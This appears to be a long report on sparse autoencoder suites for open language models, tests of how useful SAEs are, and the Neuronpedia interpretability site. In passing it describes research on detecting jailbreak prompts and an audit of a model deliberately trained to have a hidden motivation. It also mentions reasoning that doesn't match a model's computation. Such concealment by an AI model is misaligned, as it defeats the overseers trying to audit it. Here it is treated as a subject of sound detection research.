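Alibaba's Qwen team published a suite of 544 SAEs, in 14 groups, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. About three-quarters of the SAEs, including all those for Qwen3, were trained on base models, although most people use the chat versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with SAEs for three Qwen3 chat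 models. The researchers trained them on a public dataset, so others can repeat the work, whereas Google and Alibaba used private data for most of theirs.

| Suite | Released | Models | Parts of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders |
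| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Ten Gemma 3 models | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | Residual stream, attention, MLP |
| Gemma 4 SAEs | June 2026 | Several Gemma 4 models | Residual stream |
| gemma-loupe | 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B | Residual stream |

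Individuals produced the first SAEs for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* (2026) credits David Chanin, a maintainer of SAELens, with a June 2026 release. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) also covers the much larger 31B model. In *gemma-loupe*, the developer rhizomatous released SAEs with 49,152 latents each for all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, but none for the parts of the model that handle images and sound. Training used a billion tokens per SAE, a quarter of the minimum for Gemma Scope.

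### Finding toxic text and repetitive benchmarks

The Qwen team used its suite to build a toxicity detector without training a classifier. For each latent, the team compared how often it fired on 2,000 toxic texts and 2,000 clean ones, then picked up to ten latents with the largest difference. The detector labels a text as toxic if any of these latents fires on any token. On 1,000 other English texts, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 with both models the team tried.

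This is a good result for such a simple rule, and anyone can check which latent and which word triggered a warning. A linear probe could have learned from the same 4,000 labelled examples, though, so the result doesn't show that the SAE was needed. The score is also for whichever layer did best on the test texts, so it slightly overstates how well the method works.

One experiment used latents to estimate how repetitive a benchmark's questions are. The team recorded which latents were active at the end of each question. If later questions rarely activate new latents, the benchmark is probably repetitive, and a small sample of its questions should rank models in nearly the same order as the full set. The team then tested 26 partly trained models on 17 benchmarks. The repetition estimated from latents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the repetition measured from the test results.

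Comparing latents also suggested which benchmarks overlap. About 63% of the latents activated by GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also activated by MATH, a harder set, but only 10% of the latents activated by MATH were also activated by GSM8K. A developer who already uses MATH could therefore consider dropping GSM8K.

The Qwen team also fixed individual errors. When a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the latents by strength and found a Chinese-language one near the top. Suppressing it gave an answer entirely in English. This is a single case that the team chose, and the team has an obvious interest in showing that its suite is useful. But the applications are ordinary development work that would need doing even if no one were interested in SAEs.

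### Every new model needs new SAEs

An SAE works only with the layer it was trained on. Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 numbers per token at each layer and Gemma 4 E2B produces 1,536, so an SAE trained on one can't take the other's activations as input. Two models with activations of the same length would still use different directions for the same concepts. Old SAEs still work on the models they were trained on, and Neuronpedia (2026) still lists SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia 70M, but these SAEs provide no direct evidence about a new model.

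The problem can arise even between two versions of one model. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, by the developer atawfeek, tested three SAEs made for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B on the chat version. It measured variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. The SAEs scored −1008, −268 and −69, so the first had a squared error about a thousand times that of guessing the average.

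Further training on about 25 million tokens, roughly a fortieth of the billion used to train the original SAEs, raised the scores to between 0.81 and 0.87. Some damage remained, since about 15,000 of the 65,536 latents in the middle layer never fired on a test of half a million tokens. Starting from existing SAEs still saves a lot of work, and McDougall and colleagues took the same approach for the chat versions of Gemma 3.

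Researchers sometimes want to study a new model before a suite of SAEs has been released for it. The newest suite on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page is still the one for Gemma 3. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used the original Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2 but had to train an SAE from scratch for Gemma 4. It also trained a specialised SAE for Gemma 2 on a laptop graphics chip with 4 GB of memory. That SAE had only 6,144 latents, which may be enough for one subject but not for a general dictionary.

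Training SAEs may come to require less data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for Qwen3-8B that were trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. In one comparison, replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions preserved 98.4% of the model's performance with the smaller dataset and 98.9% with the larger one. Interpretability scores were 0.852 and 0.866, respectively. If this holds widely, one person could produce a rough suite of SAEs for each new model. However, SAEs that behave alike don't necessarily contain the same features, according to the paper's full title, so a latent from an SAE trained on less data may not reappear when someone trains another.

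Users also have to prepare activations exactly as the SAE's developers did. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of 44 released SAEs. The Gemma and Llama suites leave out special tokens such as the one marking the start of a text. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 take centred and rescaled activations. Qwen-Scope filters out unusually large activations, but its documentation doesn't give the exact cut-off, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the procedure.

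### Linear probes and harmful prompts

Because the suites were free to download, they also made it easy to test whether SAEs worked well. The DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope ran one of the most influential tests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, additions meant to trick a model into complying.

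The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts, checked on 1,014 similar ones, and then tested out of distribution on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were hard to recognise as harmless because they quoted a dangerous request and only asked the model to repeat it in capitals.

The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They compared this classifier with a dense linear probe, which uses all the numbers in the activation. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

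The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution prompts. A classifier using one SAE latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on the training and validation prompts but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Choosing too few latents was only part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's complete reconstruction, with every latent included, had an AUROC 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

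Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the failure came from the SAEs. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or even as a combination of a few, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no suitable latent. The cause makes little difference to someone monitoring a chatbot, though, because the linear probe works better and takes less compute.

### A fair chance on 113 datasets

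A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 classification datasets, mostly with Gemma Scope. One task was to classify whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and another was to classify whether the second half of a text followed logically from the first.

Their test simulated a practitioner choosing among tools. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier and chose the one that did best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options, chose again, and checked whether results on the test data improved. They repeated this with very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent gain in any of these conditions.

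Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing when they strengthened the standard classifiers they compared SAE probes against. Combining latents from all the tokens in a text raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard classifiers used only the last token, and when they could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

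A reader of the post objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every task, although some concepts may be clearer in another layer. Some tasks may also need many features at once, and the SAE probes could use only 16 or 128 latents. The objection is reasonable, but it mainly supports using SAEs to discover concepts nobody has thought of, since someone who already knows what to look for can still use an ordinary probe.

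SAEBench, a collection of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published in 2025, measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations and how useful its latents are for tasks such as classification and removing knowledge from a model. Kantamneni and Engels point out that newer SAE designs had improved on reconstruction but not consistently on most of the practical tasks. In their own experiments, newer designs brought at most a small gain, which could have been chance.

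### Steering a model with latents

Researchers can also use SAEs to change what a model does. Adding a latent's direction to the activations should make the model write more about the corresponding concept, as Claude did about the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of controlling Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts for each layer tested, taken from the descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents.

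A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which weights low ratings heavily. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a fluent answer that follows the instruction and leaves out the concept, rated 2, 2 and 0, scores 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to get a model to express it, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at this or at detecting concepts. The best detection method was simpler than a trained probe. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the resulting direction.

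Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the fault lay partly in how people had labelled the latents. They based their labels on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts, instead of using the usual labels from a language model. If a latent fired on most posts tagged "baseball" and on few others, they labelled it "baseball". They also checked that each latent affected the model's output, and chose its steering strength separately.

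With these changes, Gemma Scope's SAEs scored almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen find the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

Their experiment shows that released SAEs contain better steering directions than AxBench had found, but it needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It also kept only the 50 best matches between tags and latents in each run, while AxBench started with a list of concepts and tested the latents matched to them. Someone who wants to steer a model towards a particular concept may not find it among the 50.

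### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues examined whether the standard tests could distinguish a well-trained SAE from a poor one. In addition to their experiment on artificial data, in which most SAE designs missed over 90% of the features, they trained deliberately limited SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the mildest version, each direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting point. This limit leaves each direction little freedom to change, because two random directions in Gemma's activations are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

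| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests. The last test might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in and check that it still answers that people there speak French.

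Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the SAE's size explains part of the result. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The scores fell under stricter limits. With completely random directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, and its editing score fell to around 0.6. Training therefore adds something, but much less than an interpretability score of 0.90 seems to imply.

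They present this as a criticism of the tests and say explicitly that it isn't a verdict against SAEs. The criticism also casts doubt on some encouraging results. Easy tests may be part of the reason an SAE trained on 5 million tokens matches one trained on 500 million. The Qwen team's comparison of benchmarks needs only a distinctive set of latents for each question, so a partly random dictionary might work there too.

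### Finding flaws in data

SAEs were more helpful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that their harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison. The cleaner data also helped the linear probe, so the published scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

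Kantamneni and Engels also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. One latent led them to sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. Through other latents, they found that in a set of human and machine-written texts, the machine-written ones more often ended with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. They later found the same flaws without SAEs, by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. They still considered SAEs much easier to use, largely because of existing tools such as Neuronpedia, and thought the probe method might miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern.

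This supports the modest claim that SAEs save time in exploring data, though other methods can often find the same thing. None of the studies measured how much time SAEs save. A trial in which two groups search the same datasets for flaws, one with SAEs and one without, would test the claim better than another comparison of classifiers.

### Why DeepMind made another suite

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the team said it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. The two decisions are compatible because Smith and colleagues, though they had become pessimistic about improving SAEs enough to reveal a model's true concepts, still planned to keep them as a tool. They expected SAEs to be useful for investigating strange behaviour in models.

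*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions the change of priorities and says the team hopes the suite will be useful to the community. McDougall and colleagues give more specific reasons. Other researchers had done good work with the first suite, and many were now using SAEs and transcoders to trace circuits, which requires coverage of every layer. Their list of suggested projects emphasises jailbreaks, hallucinations and models whose written reasoning doesn't match what they compute. They say they are less excited about research into new SAE designs.

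The new suite also reflects problems with the first. The SAEs for each base model have counterparts for the chat model, trained on the chat model's own replies, an approach that had helped in the harmful-intent study. Matryoshka training addresses absorption. One of the projects the team suggests is finding practical tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines. Tests of this kind had earlier led the team to change course.

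The new suite also needed much less preparation because of work already done for the first. McDougall and colleagues adapted the first suite's training code and tutorial, and ARENA, a course that teaches alignment research skills, planned to replace the old SAEs in its exercises with the new ones.

The original Gemma Scope still has one use for researchers who aren't studying Gemma 2. Smith and colleagues point out that a researcher can run a dataset through an older model and its SAEs to look for flaws in the data, then use the cleaned data to train a model based on a newer, larger one. The SAEs only need to describe the text well enough to reveal a pattern, even though they don't work on the new model's activations.

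## Neuronpedia and the public browsing of model features

A released SAE is a file of numbers, so before anyone can use one of its latents, someone has to find out what kind of text makes it fire. Neuronpedia does this once and publishes the result, which lets researchers look up a latent in a web browser without loading a model. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in 2023, just before the SAE boom. Most of the major tools the site added in 2026 don't need SAEs.

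### How a latent becomes a web page

Latent 2878 belongs to a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Its page came about roughly like this:

1. Neuronpedia ran text through the model and the SAE. For this SAE, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, or about 4.7 million tokens.
2. It stored the passages where each latent fired most strongly, and recorded how often the latent fired at all. Latent 2878 fires on 2.132% of tokens, about one in 47.
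3. It worked out which words the latent makes more or less likely to come next. Latent 2878 slightly favours common words such as "and", "to" and "for".
4. A language model read some of this evidence and wrote a short explanation.
5. For some latents, a language model also scores the explanation by how well it predicts the latent's activations. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a help page, gives the maximum score as 100. Latent 2878 has no scores.
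6. The finished page has its own address. Visitors can type in text to see whether the latent fires, steer the model with it, comment on it or add it to a list. A small change to the address returns the same data in a form that programs can read.

Three different language models have each explained latent 2878, as "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". The explanations overlap, but the first describes a kind of document, the second the tokens before a number, and the third the numbers themselves. The latent fires often and may be too broad for any short description.

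A second latent, from a Gemma Scope transcoder, has a much clearer meaning, and the first two attempts still missed it. Neuronpedia lists these explanations on its page:

| Method | Language model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Gemini 2.0 Flash | bracketed citation numbers within texts |
| Old | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | citation numbers and reference identifiers in academic papers |
| New | Gemini 2.0 Flash | say number 8 |

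*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a latent whose strongest activations each came just before an "8". The old method showed the language model where the latent fired but didn't highlight the next token. The new one lists those next tokens separately, along with the words that the latent promotes, and asks for a short answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed with the old method and succeeded with the new one, so the problem was probably the evidence rather than the model. However, Lin picked the example to introduce his method, and he warns that the method may miss subtle patterns spread over longer passages.

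Bad labels can mislead people who use them to search for latents or read circuit graphs. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results improved partly because they relabelled the latents of existing SAEs. Labels can also improve after an SAE's developers have moved on. In November 2025, more than a year after the release of Gemma Scope, the site used newer language models to replace many of its labels, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

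Explaining latents on this scale became affordable only recently. EleutherAI estimated that its open pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Neuronpedia had more than 50 million explanations by March 2025. These would have cost almost $7 million at the earlier price and about $43,000 at EleutherAI's lowest price. Neuronpedia's actual spending depends on which models it used and how few of the explanations it scored.

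### From a neuron game to a research site

Neuronpedia began with neurons, after OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and released the explanations and code. Most of the explanations were poor. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, according to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls building a reference site for GPT-2 small in summer 2023, drawing on OpenAI's work and on data from Neuroscope, Neel Nanda's neuron browser. He soon turned the site into a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players looked at text that activated a neuron and guessed what the neuron responded to. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

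This was less impressive than it sounds, because the scoring often ignored context. If a neuron fired on "cat" only after a colour, the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than a more accurate one that mentioned the colour. Many neurons were also polysemantic, so no single explanation was right. While the game was still running, Cunningham and two of his co-authors supplied some SAE latents, which were less polysemantic.

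In early 2024 Neuronpedia closed the game and turned to serving SAE researchers, a change that Lin credits to Joseph Bloom of SAELens. Lin thought the game had addressed only one part of one research question. That March, the site launched an API that lets other programs use its data and models.

On March 31, 2025, Lin released Neuronpedia's code and over 4 terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million latents and other concepts, along with 3 billion stored activations. Each new research collaboration had needed the site's own engineers, and Lin hoped researchers would now write the parts they understood best. He had paused most new site features for two months to prepare the code.

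Neuronpedia next added circuit tracing, working with Anthropic. Visitors could enter a prompt and get an attribution graph within seconds. From August 2025 they could also test a graph by changing the strength of its latents. Lin (2025) demonstrates this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Albany", the capital of New York, when he suppressed the "Texas" latents, and "Texas" when he suppressed the "capital" latents.

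### Newer tools for reading activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The first turns an activation into a text description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Developers train them together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible, so the first model learns to put useful information into its descriptions.

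Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors with NLAs identified the motivation 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. NLA explanations contain made-up details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text, and generating hundreds of tokens for every activation takes too much compute for monitoring long transcripts.

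Anthropic directed readers to Neuronpedia to try natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The site runs NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, models that few people could run at home. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) give the default limit as 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, which is enough to explore a conversation but not to study thousands. They also found that an NLA could sometimes write a reasonable label for an SAE latent when given the latent's direction instead of an activation. They say they don't know why this works.

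The Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into a ranked list of words. It extends an older technique, the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activation as though it were the model's final output. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix fitted to that model, to account for the effect of later layers. In Neuronpedia's example, a Qwen model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens ranked "spiders" first.

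By July 2026 the site offered fitted lenses for 36 models. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a separate demonstration that reuses Neuronpedia's lenses, says that each was fitted on 1,000 prompts. That is far less data than the billions of tokens used for each Gemma Scope SAE, which makes it much easier to keep up with new models. It is less certain how well the lens works on small models, since *J-Lens* describes a failed replication on GPT-2.

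HeadVis, another Anthropic tool, lets visitors inspect attention heads much as they inspect latents. A visitor picks a head and sees the passages where it is most active and which tokens it connects. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduced it as a core feature in June, with over 36,000 heads from 37 models. The Assistant Axis, from January, measures how far a chat model has drifted from its usual persona during a conversation and can hold the model to that persona.

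Neuronpedia returned to neurons in November 2026. The announcement, listed on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, mentions 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million explanations from the community. Work by Arora and colleagues and by Cammarata shows that interest in neurons had revived by then. The same update added *ICA Lens*, a toolkit for finding meaningful directions in activations with a standard statistical method instead of a trained dictionary.

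### What carried over

| Added | Tool or data | Main source | Needs SAEs or transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 neurons and the game | OpenAI, Neel Nanda | No |
| Early 2024 | SAE latents | Independent researchers, later companies | Yes |
| Mid-2025 | Circuit tracing | Anthropic and its fellows | Yes |
| January 2026 | Assistant Axis | Anthropic fellows | No |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | No |
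| June 2026 | HeadVis | Anthropic | No |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | Anthropic | No |
| November 2026 | MLP neurons, ICA Lens | Neuronpedia, outside researchers | No |

The SAE data mattered less to these later tools than the website around it. A page that shows strong activations, a label and a box for testing text works for a neuron as well as for a latent. The servers that steered models with SAE latents could also steer them with any other direction. Researchers with a new method already knew they could bring it to Neuronpedia. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written soon after the Jacobian lens came out, includes a hope of getting fitted lenses onto Neuronpedia, followed by a note that they were already there.

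Adapting the site to a new kind of model or data still takes work. When OpenAI supplied a small model trained only on Python code, the usual labeling method produced useless labels such as "snippets of code". Lin and colleagues wrote a new method that produced labels like "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the Python examples, because the model had never learned many of the words in ordinary comments and variable names.

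Neuronpedia was still adding SAEs in 2026. In January it was adding more than 64 million latents from Gemma Scope 2, and later in the year people contributed SAEs for Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Gemma 4. Circuit tracing also depends on the site's pages and labels for transcoder latents. Some of this is SAE research supporting more SAE research, so the tools that work without SAEs are better evidence that Neuronpedia no longer depends on the SAE boom.

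### Browsers made for one release

Companies had published similar browsers before. In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, which had images of what the neurons in eight vision models responded to (Synced, *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope*, 2020). According to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI thought Microscope's main value was in providing "persistent, shared artefacts" that would help researchers compare models over the long term.

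In June 2024 OpenAI released another browser, with 65,536 latents from its own SAEs. Willison, a software developer who tried it, found a latent that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. Each browser presented models chosen by one company, whereas Neuronpedia accepts work from anyone. Neuronpedia also hosts SAEs that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 small, so visitors can examine them with the same tools they use for other SAEs.

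HeadVis is available both as code released by Anthropic and as a version hosted by Neuronpedia. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, carries a notice that the company doesn't maintain it or accept contributions. Neuronpedia published updates to its version within about a month of launching it. A research team has little reason to keep working on an interface once the paper is out, so other people have to maintain it if they want it to last.

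### Counting visitors and papers

The best usage figure dates from June 2025, when Lin reported a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. Six people could account for nearly all of those calls if each downloaded the 16,384 latents in the SAE containing latent 2878 one at a time. Lin and Chanin later asked users to download the data in bulk instead, and the API count excludes bulk downloads. Visitors also made almost 5,000 attribution graphs within a few weeks of the feature's launch. This is a better sign of interest because each graph takes a deliberate request, but many of those visitors may have been trying the feature once out of curiosity.

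Research that relied on the site is easier to interpret. In a 2025 preprint, Giuseppe Birardi automatically grouped the latents in attribution graphs into concepts and used Neuronpedia's measures to check how much of the model's computation the simplified graphs preserved. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, wrote a program that uses a technique from systems biology to search for recurring patterns in Neuronpedia-compatible graphs. Melissa Wessel built a site for comparing two latents side by side. Kantamneni and Engels also said the site made it easier to search for flaws in datasets.

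Neuronpedia publicised the first three projects, and all of them study latents or graphs. They show that outsiders build on the site's data, but not how often people use it to investigate a practical problem with a model. A survey of papers that cite the site would measure this better, if it separated those that needed the site from those that only linked to a latent.

### Who keeps it running

Lin paid for the site himself at first. Each explanation a player submitted cost about $0.24 to score, so he limited players to three new ones a day, a cap he later raised to ten. A three-month grant followed, then a year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing risks from AI. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters as well. Small donations seem to provide almost none of its funding. The public donation page for Decode,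 the organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, shows a single donor, David Chanin, who maintains SAELens.

Anthropic funds Neuronpedia and is the main supplier of its new tools. Of the nine releases featured on the home page in November 2026, five came from Anthropic or its fellows. The company's interpretability team had been moving away from SAEs, and the site's newest tools reflected that shift. The relationship lets outsiders try methods on Neuronpedia without setting up the code themselves, but the site could have much less to publish if Anthropic's priorities changed.

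The team is small, so one large project can delay the rest. In June 2025 Lin apologised for a backlog of outside code contributions that had built up while he was working on circuit tracing. Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025, but Chanin, Hanna and colleagues were still uploading some of its pages and labels at the end of January, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026). They credit several people outside the site's core team, including the developers of nnsight, with work that Neuronpedia relies on.

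Lin has written or co-written every blog post whose authors are known, and he built interp-engine for the site. His departure would therefore be harder on Neuronpedia than the change of maintainers was on TransformerLens. Opening the code reduced the risk, since anyone can now run a copy with the public data. A copy could keep the SAE pages online for little money. Steering and NLAs would be harder to keep running, because somebody would have to pay for the GPUs, and a new host would have to earn the trust of the companies that now give Neuronpedia their methods to publish.

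## Researchers trained during the booms

According to MATS, a fellowship he attended, Joseph Bloom worked on TransformerLens and SAELens and is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He took what he learned from writing code for these tools to his new job, and other people can maintain the code.

Researchers like Bloom are harder to count than the tools and datasets the booms left. Nobody keeps a list of people who learned to do research by training SAEs or reward models. The best evidence comes from training programmes that follow up with former participants, but these programmes also cover many other subjects.

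### Cheap experiments and quick feedback

People learn research mostly by doing it, and they learn faster when each attempt is short. During the SAE boom, a student could have an idea in the morning and know by evening that it didn't work. Students could use TransformerLens to run small models in an online notebook, and many projects didn't require training an SAE after Gemma Scope made a set of trained ones available. Training one from scratch could also take less than a day.

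Beginners also had plenty of open questions to work on. At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in interpretability for newcomers. Each new SAE then raised similar questions, such as what a latent responds to, whether changing it changes the model's answers, and whether it reappears in a second SAE trained on the same data. A beginner could pick one, copy the method of an earlier paper, and get a new result.

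Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that students didn't need the most advanced models. He likened open models such as Qwen and Llama to yesterday's best models and considered them good enough for excellent interpretability research. But he thought research on overseeing and controlling AI depended more on access to newer models.

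Newcomers could also publish quickly. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, were the most common kind of publication, at 45%. Readers may comment on a post the same day, while conference reviewers take months. But beginners who learn from one another's posts also pick up one another's bad habits. For example, newcomers had little reason to question the custom of judging SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations.

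The RLHF boom was harder to join because preference data and PPO runs were expensive. People mostly learned the method inside companies or in open groups such as CarperAI. Learning it became much cheaper in late 2023, with UltraFeedback and DPO.

### Fellowships, a course and a textbook

| Route | Length | Recent intake | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | Research with an outside mentor |
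| ARENA | Five weeks | 26 finishers from 571 applicants, mid-2026 | Programming exercises and a short project |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | Over 200 people since early 2025 | Research with an Anthropic mentor |
| Lambert's textbook and lectures | Any | Open to everyone | Independent study |

MATS began in late 2021, before either boom peaked, and has trained more than 527 people. Fellows work in Berkeley or London. They receive $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing. MATS lists the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues among its fellows' research, so the programme helped start the SAE boom and also trained people during it.

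The programme is large compared with the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical AI safety staff at 620. Not all MATS alumni do technical work, but the subjects its mentors choose can still affect what a sizeable part of the field knows. Interpretability featured in 52% of the final presentations in the winter of 2023–24, and the organisers decided this was too much. By the next summer, MATS had at least four mentors in AI governance and others in interpretability, evaluations and oversight.

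ARENA, founded by Callum McDougall, teaches people to build and test things before they take on their own research. Its latest impact report describes the London course of May and June 2026, in which participants work in pairs. After an optional introduction to neural networks, they spend a week on interpretability, using TransformerLens to replicate results from well-known papers. They then spend a week on reinforcement learning, including PPO and RLHF, and a week on testing language models, before doing a final project.

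Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for interpretability and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning. Confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. ARENA collected these opinions on the last day of a course that people had enjoyed, and a practical exam before and after would be more convincing. One participant thought the course wasn't much faster than self-study, but had provided the structure and motivation to get through the material.

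ARENA still uses its teaching materials, though enthusiasm for the methods they cover has faded. SAEs are now one of 11 topics in the interpretability week, to which the staff have added linear probes, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The reinforcement learning week now includes RLVR. A teacher who has exercises on hooks or PPO can add a lesson on a newer method without rewriting the rest.

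Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Fellows now choose from projects that Anthropic mentors propose, and they get about $15,000 a month for computing. According to Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski worked on one early project, circuit-tracer, with mentors Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey.

Anthropic reports that over 65% of all its fellows have published work from their fellowship. The share was above 80% for the first cohort, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The overall share may be lower only because recent fellows have had less time to finish their papers.

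Nathan Lambert's textbook and lectures on RLHF require no application, and the book is free online. They explain reward models, PPO, DPO and RLVR in one place, so newcomers don't have to piece the subject together from papers with different notation. Nobody tracks the readers, so how many went on to do research is unknown.

### What the alumni surveys found

MATS sent its 2024 survey to people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) answered. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The headline figure of 78% combines these two groups.

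More than half of the alumni didn't answer the survey. The 72 who did were 46% of the total, so there were about 157 alumni, and the 78% corresponds to 56 people. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it.

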